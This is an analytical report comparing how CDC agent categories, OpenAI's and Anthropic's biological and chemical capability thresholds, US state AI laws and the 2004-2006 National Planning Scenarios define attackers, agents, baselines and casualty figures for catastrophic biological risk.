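Fixed lists also go out of date. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists*, call lists of species "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses. In 2010, for instance, scientists identified a bacterium that causes an anthrax-like disease, but the US government took six years to add it to the Select Agent list. According to *Computational and Systems Biology Advances to Enable Bioagent Agnostic Signatures*, the virus that causes COVID-19 was not on any list before the outbreak. Engineered agents are even harder to list.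 As Millett and colleagues explain, biotechnology increasingly combines parts of different organisms, so the species a part came from may be a poor guide to the danger. This is a serious problem for claims about biological design tools, which LaLonde and colleagues expected to help mainly with enhanced and novel agents.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* therefore recommends testing what a model enables people to do instead of whether it deals with particular pathogens. This avoids the gaps in a list but gives up a clear boundary. Anyone can look up whether an agent is in Category A, but experts may disagree about whether a change makes an agent more dangerous. Millett and colleagues acknowledge that policies based on broad principles have already led to disputes about what their wording covers. They would keep lists for controlling access to whole organisms, and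 *Beyond the List* similarly argues for supplementing lists, not replacing them.

The reply to the objection about adversaries is that the categories are meant to guide preparation rather than predict attacks. Rotz and colleagues accepted that small attacks may be more likely than large ones, but argued that health agencies must still prepare for a large one because its consequences would be catastrophic. A hospital needs to know what it would lack if smallpox appeared, whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. There is also little evidence for ranking agents by likelihood, since *From pandemics to preparedness* counts only 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. Even the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concedes that CDC's approach was understandable, and to some extent necessary, because intelligence was scarce.

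This is a good defence of what CDC did with the categories in 1999, but a much weaker defence of using them in a threat claim, as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has done with the phrase "CDC Class A" (CDC's own word is "category"). A category describes what the health system will need if someone releases the agent. Whether anyone could or would release it, with or without AI, requires separate evidence about the actor.

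## Actors and agents in AI developers' capability thresholds

The phrase "CDC Class A" comes from one of OpenAI's capability thresholds. Such thresholds are more specific than most public warnings because a developer cannot apply one without some idea of the attacker, the agent and the baseline.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means relative to a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which excludes people with no training.

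A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, such as a new agent comparable to those in the CDC's top category. Or, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches Critical, the company says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

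High therefore pairs novices with known agents, and Critical pairs experts with novel ones. A model that could help a novice develop a novel agent would also come under Critical, since it could presumably help an expert do the same. Neither threshold covers experts who work with known agents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the wording of High and Critical, while Tier 1 includes a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". Suppose a model raised a trained group's chance of producing a known agent from 10% to 50%. That is a large uplift, but only Tier 1 fits, because the group are not novices and the agent is not novel.

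The second route to Critical does not specify an attacker. Somebody has to instruct the model, but that person's skill hardly matters. This route also covers more agents than the first, because regulated agents include toxins and bacteria that do not spread between people. It is less clear which stages of an attack the model must complete, because the definition ends with making the agent, whereas OpenAI's example for Tier 3 is a model that carries out everything from design to deployment by itself.

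### Why the baseline year matters

OpenAI's baseline year falls before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. A fixed year has the advantage of capturing the combined effect of successive models. In a hypothetical example, 2 in 100 novices can complete a task with the tools of 2021, 5 with those of 2023, 7 with the best existing models and 8 with a new model. The success rate with the new model is four times the 2021 rate and 60% higher than the 2023 rate, but only about 14% higher than the rate with the best existing models. A company that looked only at the last comparison could release a series of models, each with a negligible effect, while the total risk kept growing.

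The drawback of a 2021 baseline is that nobody can now run a trial under 2021 conditions. Anthropic, whose 2025 policy measured risk against 2023, acknowledged that the comparison is "hard to make in practice". In trials like the one by Hong and colleagues, the control group uses the internet as it exists during the trial, so the result shows uplift over a more recent baseline than either company's.

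OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, uses a more recent baseline when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, because it considers the risk from other developers' models. A model could therefore reach the High threshold by adding a great deal over the tools of 2021, yet add little to the risk that already exists when OpenAI wants to release it.

### Anthropic's revisions

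Anthropic has changed its wording more often. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two CBRN thresholds. CBRN-3 was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science or engineering degrees, to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic assumed these people had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. It compared what they could do with full access to the model to what they could do with "2023-level online resources".

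The policy's summary table and appendix differed on which stages of an attack the model had to help with. The table required it to help people both create or obtain a weapon and deploy it, while the appendix required it to help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that helped only with production would have met the appendix's threshold but not the table's.

Anthropic added the higher threshold, CBRN-4, in March 2025. It covered a new actor, "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. Anthropic defined the necessary uplift as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Designing novel weapons was only one example of how a model might do this, so the weapon could also use a known agent.

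In its May 2025 revision, Anthropic kept both definitions but stopped requiring the CBRN-3 security standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak that works on nearly any request than through theft. It said a few employees able to steal the model would not change the risk much. This reasoning shows more clearly than the threshold itself that Anthropic was worried about the number of novices.

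Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite released in February 2026, set one threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and another for "novel" ones. The company's system cards, its published reports on new models, call these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 kept the actor from CBRN-3, people with basic technical backgrounds, but dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. It also added a casualty scale of sorts by requiring that the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The definition no longer included a baseline year or assumptions about time and money.

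The higher threshold changed more, and Anthropic changed it again in May 2026, in version 3.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The current version, 3.4, has the same wording for this threshold.

| Dimension | CBRN-4, March 2025 | CB-2, February 2026 | CB-2, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A moderately resourced state programme with experts | Any threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
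| Agent class | Any CBRN weapon | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Novel chemical or biological weapons |
| Attack stage | Development | Creating or obtaining, and deploying | Everything from design to deployment |
| Casualty scale | None | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | The world in 2023 | None in the definition | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Uplift | Entry-level PhDs approximate a world-class state team | "Significantly help" | The model replaces one of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists |

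The February revision removed the requirement for a state and narrowed the agent class to novel weapons. The May revision lowered the casualty scale, restored a baseline and defined the required uplift more precisely.

### Clarification or change?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 calls the May revision a "clarification of the intent" of the earlier threshold. Anthropic believed that its past arguments that a model had not crossed the earlier threshold would also hold for the revised one. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a note from a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers might disagree.

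The new wording is easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. A model that could replace a specialist in developing a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross only the May threshold. If a model could not replace the specialist but saved an expert-backed team years of work on a far more harmful weapon, it would cross only the February one. Even so, Anthropic may well have meant the same thing by both versions.

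The difference may have affected a decision. Two weeks after the revision, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. "Significantly uplift" is very close to the February threshold's "significantly help". Under the February wording, Anthropic would have had to argue that the weapons were not novel or could not cause damage far beyond COVID-19, or that the model's help did not extend to creating and deploying them. Under the May wording, it only had to argue that the model could not substitute for a world-leading specialist.

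### One model under both companies' policies

A hypothetical developer tests its model on science graduates with no specialised training. With the model's help, 8 in 100 produce a harmless stand-in for a known toxin, compared with 2 in 100 of those using only tools available in 2021. The model does not help them release it.

The model has probably reached OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns creating known threats, because a fourfold increase over the 2021 baseline could well count as "meaningful" assistance. It has probably not reached Anthropic's CB-1, which covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage and requires help with deploying them as well as making or obtaining them. A toxin can harm only the people it reaches, so if the model didn't help with release, the developer would struggle to show that the toxin had that potential.

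A model could also reach CB-1 without reaching OpenAI's High threshold. If it helped the graduates acquire and release an agent that someone else had made, but did not help them make one, it could reach CB-1, because "create/obtain" includes acquisition. It would not reach High, because the graduates would have created nothing.

For the higher thresholds, suppose the model also enables an expert to develop a novel agent as dangerous as those in CDC's Category A, but a team would still have to recruit a leading specialist to turn it into a weapon and release it. Enabling the expert is enough to cross OpenAI's Critical threshold, so OpenAI would have to halt further development. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold requires the model to make up for the missing specialist through to the weapon's deployment, so Anthropic could continue developing the same model under its policy and report that the model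 had not crossed CB-2.

In practice, neither company decides by wording alone, and each might reach the opposite decision on these results. But calling a model "below the threshold" means little without specifying whose threshold and, for Anthropic's higher threshold, which version.

### What "cannot rule out" means in the system cards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which guard against misuse and against theft of the model by non-state attackers. The company's evidence included trials of how much the model helped people with acquisition, experts' attempts to get dangerous help from it, and written tests of biological knowledge. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough uplift to require ASL-3.

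Anthropic applied ASL-3 because its policy required it to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold or else "act as though the model has surpassed" it. An unclear result therefore counted as a crossing. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold "even in the absence of direct evidence" when it could not rule this out. It notes that some of its tests can show that a model is below a threshold but cannot show that a model has crossed it.

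Treating a model as over a capability threshold when it might not be is sensible for choosing safeguards but misleading for counting dangerous models. If a company treats ten models this way, and each has a 20% chance of being over the threshold, then on average only two of them are. Someone who cites all ten as models that can help novices make weapons is mistaking the company's precaution for evidence of what the models can do.

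More recent system cards use slightly different language. Anthropic described the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, as "limited", with some uncertainty. It treated Claude Opus 5, released in July, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 ones. Anthropic (2026) reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, in the system card summary on its Transparency Hub. Treating a model as having CB-1 capabilities is still a decision about how to handle it, and leaves open whether novices could really make a weapon with it.

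Anthropic classed both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, yet gave them different safeguards. The two models scored about the same on three automated tests related to CB-1. However, the company estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was well below Opus 5.5 at developing new weapons and struggled with longer, open-ended research. It therefore released Sonnet 5.5 with the narrower filters it had used for Opus 5. The broader safeguards on Opus 5.5 also limit access to biology research that could be used for good or harm.

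For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October 2026, Anthropic ran only automated tests, without human experts or participants. It reasoned that stronger models had not reached CB-2, so this weaker one had not either. This saves effort and is sound as long as the models rank in the same order across the relevant abilities. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on one part of one test, although Anthropic found that it could make little use of this advantage. The conclusion about Haiku 5.5 also depends mainly on Anthropic's assessment of the stronger models, so an error in that assessment would undermine it.

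The same underlying model can also come with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk biology tasks. A finding about whether the model meets a capability threshold applies to both, but how many people can use that capability depends on the configuration. Developers normally assess thresholds by testing models without their safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, tests versions that almost never refuse, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from them.

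### Who decides what "significantly" means

Neither company gives a number for "significantly help" or "meaningful" assistance, so people at each company have to interpret the threshold. They work for a company that earns money by releasing the model. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) resolved unintended ambiguities. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject.

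The news site gentic.news argues that the problem is worse for CB-2, because such a high level of ability is hard to measure, which biases assessments towards finding that a model has not crossed the threshold. It suggests intermediate warning levels that would trigger precautions earlier. It also notes that Anthropic introduced protections for both thresholds with Mythos 5, even though the company found that the model had crossed only CB-1. This weakens the objection somewhat. But for novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry have defences that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to overcome reliably, and it does not unconditionally promise to meet that standard itself.

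In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but thought that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on for later models. Anthropic (2026) expressed a similar worry about its threshold for automated AI research, writing in February that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". That threshold does not concern biology, but the same difficulty arises whenever a model does so well on the available tests that they no longer show how far it is from a threshold.

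The developers have several reasons for relying on judgement. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests that it had fixed in advance, explaining that such tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warranted. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. OpenAI says its automated tests measure only proxies for the abilities that matter. It sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold, then considers all the evidence, including how reliable each test was. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

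For these reasons, a company should not decide whether to release a model on the basis of one test score, which an answer-key error or a badly designed task could distort. But the critics are also complaining about what the evidence is supposed to show, not only about how to judge it. A company could define "significantly" as at least doubling a novice's chance of success, and still use judgement to decide whether its tests, trials and expert opinions together point to a doubling. The science of testing would be just as immature, but outsiders could see which question the company was trying to answer.

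In 2025, Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" but kept a list of particular CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. As with the Senate testimony, the need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold the list, but not to omit a minimum level of uplift.

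Anthropic's current policy also provides for external reviewers of its Risk Reports, the regular assessments that cover its models together. The reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and they publish their disagreements with its main claims. They can check whether Anthropic has overlooked evidence or reasoned badly. But if they think a model "significantly" helps novices and the company does not, the policy has no figure for deciding who is right.

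## Casualty numbers in AI laws and company policies

Anthropic's policy has no figure for "significantly", but three US states have defined "catastrophic" with one. California was the first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. The act, usually called SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents.

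### The figure in three state laws

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the enacted text, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property damage or losses.

The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. An attack by a person with a chatbot's help would normally fall under the first.

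New York's RAISE Act has the same figures. The legislature passed one version in 2025 and then replaced it with an amendment, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes as the final version. The amendment's definition matches California's almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The definition in Illinois' SB 315, which is now law, does too (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), although developers in Illinois have until 2028 to publish their risk frameworks.

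Some secondary accounts of these laws contain errors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the number of casualties as "50 or more", but the lowest qualifying number is 51. It also lists the casualties and the types of conduct as alternatives, although the act requires both the conduct and the scale of harm. If they were alternatives, expert-level help with a weapon would be a catastrophic risk even if the weapon could harm only one person. The Daily Herald gave Illinois' property damage figure as $1 million instead of $1 billion.

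The casualty threshold was higher in earlier drafts. One California State Assembly committee analysis lists it as more than 100 people, and another, for a hearing in September 2025, lists it as more than 50. New York's earlier bill, on the New York State Senate's website, set it at 100 or more. California's legislative findings mention biological attacks but do not explain the choice of 50.

### The European code

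The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code from 2025 that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists CBRN risk as one of four "systemic" risks that developers must assess, but gives no number of deaths or injuries for it. The Code describes the risk by a model's effects, such as making it much easier for attackers to get started or greatly increasing the harm they could do.

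A description like this can cover a model that a casualty minimum may miss, such as one that makes small attacks much more common. But it gives outsiders little basis for arguing that a developer has set its threshold in the wrong place. The AI Act does set a very low threshold for reporting harm that has already happened, because a single death can make an event a "serious incident".

### OpenAI's two scales

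The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill "many individuals". The 2025 version replaced "many individuals" with "thousands of people" and defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of that many people, or the same amount of economic damage.

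OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework gives a much lower figure. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI uses the phrase "severe harm" in both frameworks, for thousands of casualties in one and more than 50 deaths in the other.

OpenAI wrote the newer Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, including California's, and the figures in it closely follow the state's. The company uses the Preparedness Framework to decide which dangers deserve its closest attention. OpenAI says it set a high threshold there so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. The Frontier Governance Framework also notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

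Severity is one of five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it closely under the Preparedness Framework. Another is that the outcome must be "net new", meaning that the tools of about 2021 did not make it possible at that scale, for that type of attacker or at that cost. A novice who became able to kill thousands would meet this criterion, but a state programme that could already do so without AI would not. Quoting the casualty number alone therefore leaves out the type of attacker and the baseline, which also help determine whether a risk qualifies.

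The two scales are consistent, because any incident that kills thousands also kills more than 50. The lower figure doesn't seem to change much about which models need stronger safeguards, since the upper two capability tiers in the 2026 document repeat the wording of the 2025 thresholds, and neither set of tiers contains a minimum number of deaths. Most of the roughly fortyfold difference between the two definitions comes from the legal purpose of the 2026 document, rather than from OpenAI becoming more cautious in a year.

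### What the numbers leave open

The three state laws count deaths and serious injuries, while OpenAI's 2026 figure mentions only deaths. The laws' definitions do not say what makes an injury serious. An infection that puts someone in intensive care presumably counts, but a week of food poisoning may not. If an agent makes many people ill but kills few, whether an attack reaches a law's casualty threshold could depend on which illnesses count as serious injuries.

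**One incident or a campaign.** Suppose an attacker carries out five releases in a month and each kills 12 people. The total of 60 deaths meets the threshold in the state laws if the releases count as one incident. If they count as five, each falls far short of it. The laws do not define "single incident", so a court or agency would have to decide whether the releases were connected closely enough to count as one.

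OpenAI's 2025 definition doesn't require the harm to occur in a single incident. If a model led to 100 separate attacks that killed 20 people each, the 2,000 deaths could count as severe harm under that definition, even though no single attack reached the states' much lower figure. This is a realistic concern for OpenAI, because the risk it associates with its High threshold is an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks with known agents.

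**Direct deaths and a later epidemic.** The toll from a contagious agent depends on when it is counted. In a hypothetical outbreak, a release infects 5 people, each case infects two others, and one case in ten is fatal. After five further rounds of infection, there have been 315 cases and about 31 deaths, and after six, 635 and about 63. The laws cover harm "arising from" an incident, which suggests that later infections count, but they contain no time limit and no rule for deaths that a faster public health response would have prevented.

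None of the laws defines what it means for a model to "materially contribute" to harm. The model need not be the only cause, but the laws don't specify how much likelier or deadlier it must make an attack, so the phrase isn't a measure of uplift. New York's final act also lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible.

The state laws do contain a baseline of sorts, because they exclude risks from information already publicly available in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, but it may be able to by pointing to a textbook. This baseline moves as people publish more, unlike OpenAI's, which is fixed at 2021. It also compares information rather than people's abilities. If a model turned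 scattered public facts into months of guidance, lawyers could disagree about whether the facts had been available in a "substantially similar form".

The laws are also limited to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Many biological design tools are too specialised or too small to qualify, so an attack using only such a tool would fall outside the definition even if it killed thousands.

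### An attack with 40 deaths and 30 serious injuries

In a hypothetical incident, an attacker gets expert-level help from a leading chatbot to make a toxin and releases it once, killing 40 people and seriously injuring 30 others. Property damage is negligible. The chatbot's help clearly mattered, and the information was not available elsewhere.

| Definition | Scale | Does the incident reach it? |
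|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, as enacted | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Yes, with 70, if deaths and injuries are added together |
| New York's bill before the amendment | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No number | The Code cannot settle it by counting |
| OpenAI, 2023 | "Many individuals" | Unclear |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | No |
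| OpenAI, 2026 | More than 50 deaths | Not on the stated figure |

The natural way to read the state laws is to add deaths and injuries together. Someone could argue that they require either more than 50 deaths or more than 50 serious injuries, and this attack would then meet neither condition. But that reading would, oddly, include an attack with 51 serious injuries and no deaths while excluding one with 40 deaths and 30 serious injuries.

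OpenAI's 2026 figure gives a different answer from California's, but OpenAI's framework can still cover the same case. OpenAI introduces the figure with the word "including", so it is an example and not a limit. The company also says that the framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them, and California's definition counts the injured people. If 11 of the 30 injured people later died, the total of 51 deaths would also meet OpenAI's stated figure.

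The table compares an event with definitions that mostly concern risks, and a model can pose a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. For events, the state laws use the term "critical safety incident", which includes harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". That wording would support two opposing arguments if the same attack had killed 40 people and injured nobody. A developer might say that no catastrophic risk had materialised, since fewer than 51 people were harmed. A regulator might answer that the attack could easily have killed hundreds, so the risk had materialised despite the lower toll.

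Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) is a critical safety incident if it results in the death or bodily injury of just one person. A biological attack that resulted from such access could therefore require a report even if it harmed fewer than 50 people.

### Why a duty to report can have a low number

A low number makes more sense when the duty attached to it is cheap. If a measure costs c, and would prevent a harm of size h that has probability p, it is worth taking on average when

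p × h > c

At an invented probability of 1 in 1,000, a report that costs $10,000 is worth making if it would prevent more than $10 million of harm. Withdrawing a model at a cost of $1 billion is worth it only if that would prevent more than $1 trillion of harm. Reports rarely prevent the whole harm, and nobody knows the probability this precisely, but the comparison shows why legislators might reasonably set a much lower threshold for reporting than for a ban.

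The history of New York's bill partly fits this reasoning. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the earlier version prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm began at 100 people. The final act has no such prohibition, and its figure is more than 50. The lighter duty may not be the reason New York lowered the number, since the amendment also brought the act closer to California's.

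California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once a developer has good reason to believe that one has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Waiting for thousands of casualties before reporting would defeat the purpose of these deadlines, especially with a contagious agent, because officials can do most to stop an outbreak while it is small.

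A low threshold can also make it unclear which attacks a developer has assessed. A toxin released in one building and a virus that starts a pandemic can both cause more than 50 casualties, so a developer's statement that it has assessed "catastrophic risk" could refer to either. Developers could focus on the smaller, more familiar case and neglect the larger one, a problem that OpenAI's higher threshold is meant to avoid. A legislature could keep the low threshold for reports and ask developers to assess much larger attacks separately.

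None of these figures is a forecast. The state laws don't specify the probability of an attack, when it would happen or who would carry it out. They apply to developers based on the computing power they use and, for the heavier duties, annual revenue above $500 million. A company that met those conditions would have to publish a framework even if it believed its models posed no risk. From 2027, California must review each year whether to update its definitions of frontier models and developers, but the casualty figure is not listed for review.

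The change from thousands of casualties to more than 50 deaths in OpenAI's documents does not mean that the company now expects smaller attacks. A percentage from an expert survey about attacks with more than 100,000 deaths is at best a lower bound on the chance of a "catastrophic" event under California's law.

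## Government planning scenarios for biological attacks

The US government assigned death tolls to specific hypothetical biological attacks two decades before California's legislators chose their figure of 50. In December 2003 President George W. Bush issued a directive on emergency preparedness. The Homeland Security Council, a White House body, led the work on 15 National Planning Scenarios, which described hypothetical events so that government agencies could all prepare for the same ones. The council's summaries date from July 2004, and fuller versions followed in 2005 and 2006.

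Twelve of the scenarios are terrorist attacks and three are natural disasters: an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Four of the attacks are biological, involving anthrax, plague, contaminated food and foot-and-mouth disease in livestock. The summaries include estimates of deaths, injuries, economic cost and recovery time.

In July 2005, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the scenarios. DHS listed the tasks each event would require and merged duplicates, which left more than 1,600. It then picked out about 300 critical tasks and worked out which capabilities police, fire and health services would need to perform them. For instance, handing out antibiotics quickly would help after an anthrax or plague attack. The council left out floods and industrial accidents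 because it thought responders already had well-tested ways of dealing with them.

### The figures for anthrax and plague

Bea (2005) summarised the scenarios for Congress in *The National Preparedness System*, and Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* reproduces his table. Other figures come from press coverage of a draft, in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Officials outline scenarios for terror training* and in newspaper reports quoted in SourceWatch's wiki entry *National Planning Scenarios*.

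| Scenario | Summary table | Press coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 13,000 "fatalities and injuries"; billions of dollars | 13,200 deaths among 350,000 people exposed, or 13,300 among 328,000 |
| Plague | 2,500 deaths and 7,000 injuries; millions of dollars | 2,500 deaths and 8,000 people sick |
| Contaminated food | 300 deaths and 400 people in hospital; millions of dollars | No figure |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | No human casualties; hundreds of millions of dollars | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
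| Influenza pandemic (natural) | 87,000 deaths and 300,000 people in hospital; $70 billion to $160 billion | The same deaths and hospital cases |

The three totals for anthrax are so close that they probably come from the same estimate. But the total in the summary table includes both deaths and injuries, while both press figures are for deaths only. All three would be consistent if about 13,200 of about 13,300 casualties died, though none of the accounts gives that breakdown. An attack with 5,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries would also match the summary table. Anyone who cites the scenario as "an attack that kills at least 10,000 people" is therefore relying on the press figures.

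The sources give the same number of plague deaths, 2,500, but different numbers of people who fall ill. About 31% of patients die if the press figure of 8,000 sick people includes the deaths, and about 24% die if it doesn't, since there are then 10,500 patients. The summary table's figures give about 26%.

### An attacker without an identity

The scenarios specify the agent but attribute the attacks to a "Universal Adversary", an abstract entity for use in simulations. According to the Centre for Research on Globalisation (2005), a critic of the Bush administration, this entity could stand for foreign terrorists, domestic radical groups, state-sponsored adversaries or disgruntled employees. These categories cover nearly every actor tier, from a lone individual to a state-backed group.

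This vagueness about the attacker does little harm when planning a response, because a hospital with thousands of plague patients needs the same beds and medicines whoever caused the outbreak. But police trying to prevent the attack need to know much more about the attacker, and so does an AI company trying to judge whether its chatbot would make a difference.

When a scenario leaves the actor unspecified, readers may also supply their own. The Centre for Research on Globalisation added its own labels, describing the domestic radicals as antiwar and civil rights groups and the disgruntled employees as union activists.

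Federal guidance on emergency exercises also used the name "Universal Adversary", but for a more definite opponent. In *The Universal Adversary Mindset*, Riecker quotes a description of a fictional adversary that combines the tactics of known terrorists and is often played by a "red team". He adds that he hears less and less about the idea.

### Why a scenario is not a forecast

A planning scenario describes what would happen if an attack occurred, such as about 13,200 deaths in the anthrax scenario. A forecast also needs a probability and a date. The anthrax scenario is compatible with a yearly chance of 1%, which gives an expected toll of 132 deaths a year, and with a yearly chance of one in a million, which gives about one death every 76 years.

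The scenarios also don't show which attack poses more risk, because they give no probabilities. The anthrax attack kills about five times as many people as the plague attack, but the plague attack would account for more expected deaths if it were ten times as likely. DHS officials told GAO that they had not ranked the scenarios by risk, although SourceWatch writes that the list ranked pandemic influenza as the most likely and most deadly disaster. Influenza has the highest death toll in the summary table, but the table gives no death toll for the nuclear attack.

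They also told GAO that the scenarios were not meant to be "predictive", and that DHS had focused on consequences because the probability of a terrorist attack was so uncertain. In March 2005 officials said they had no credible sign that anyone was planning such attacks, and the FBI said there was no evidence that terrorists had the means to carry them out. These statements are consistent with the death tolls, because estimating what an attack would do does not require believing that anybody is able to mount it.

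More than twenty years without an anthrax attack on this scale therefore does not show that the scenario was wrong. Its death toll could still be wrong, and specialists can check it by modelling the same release with different assumptions about treatment. The government decides whether an agent threatens national security through a separate process, the material threat determination.

The number in a warning that "AI could help terrorists kill 13,000 people with anthrax" could come from a US government planning scenario. But that scenario is much older than today's chatbots, and it includes no estimate of how much any tool would improve an attacker's chances.

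### How the draft became public

On the evening of 15 March 2005, *The New York Times* reported on a draft of the scenarios that it had found on a Hawaii state website. DHS still considered the document confidential but planned to publish a version within months. Salon's *A different kind of color-coded alert?* (2005) described the posting as accidental. AP's *Security Report Outlines Terror Scenarios* (2005) said several states had posted the draft, but DHS found the next day that no other state had linked to it.

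Hawaii had posted the document on purpose. According to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Terror contingency plans yanked off state Web site* (2005), the state's civil defence department put it online in late November 2004 so that firefighters, police and medical workers could comment. State officials said that DHS had sent it by ordinary e-mail, with no confidential marking. A spokesman, Charles Anthony, conceded only that the state should have removed it sooner, since the comment period had ended on 17 January. Hawaii's adjutant general, Robert Lee, gave a different date, saying that the state had received the document about six weeks earlier. Hawaii seems to have misunderstood the document's status, which DHS could have prevented by labelling it.

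Hawaii took the draft down at DHS's request. Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff called the posting an error. In Firehouse's *Americans Must Accept Threat Of Terror Attack, Chertoff Says*, he also promised to "resist the temptation to give information prematurely" about specific threats.

Removing the draft did little to restrict access to it. Shostack + Friends' *DHS Planning Better* (2005) pointed readers to a copy on Cryptome, a website that collects government documents. Inside Defense later found versions from 2005 and 2006 through a simple web search, including on the websites of *The Washington Post* and the state of Oregon. Inside Defense contrasted them with the Pentagon's planning scenarios, which the military guards closely.

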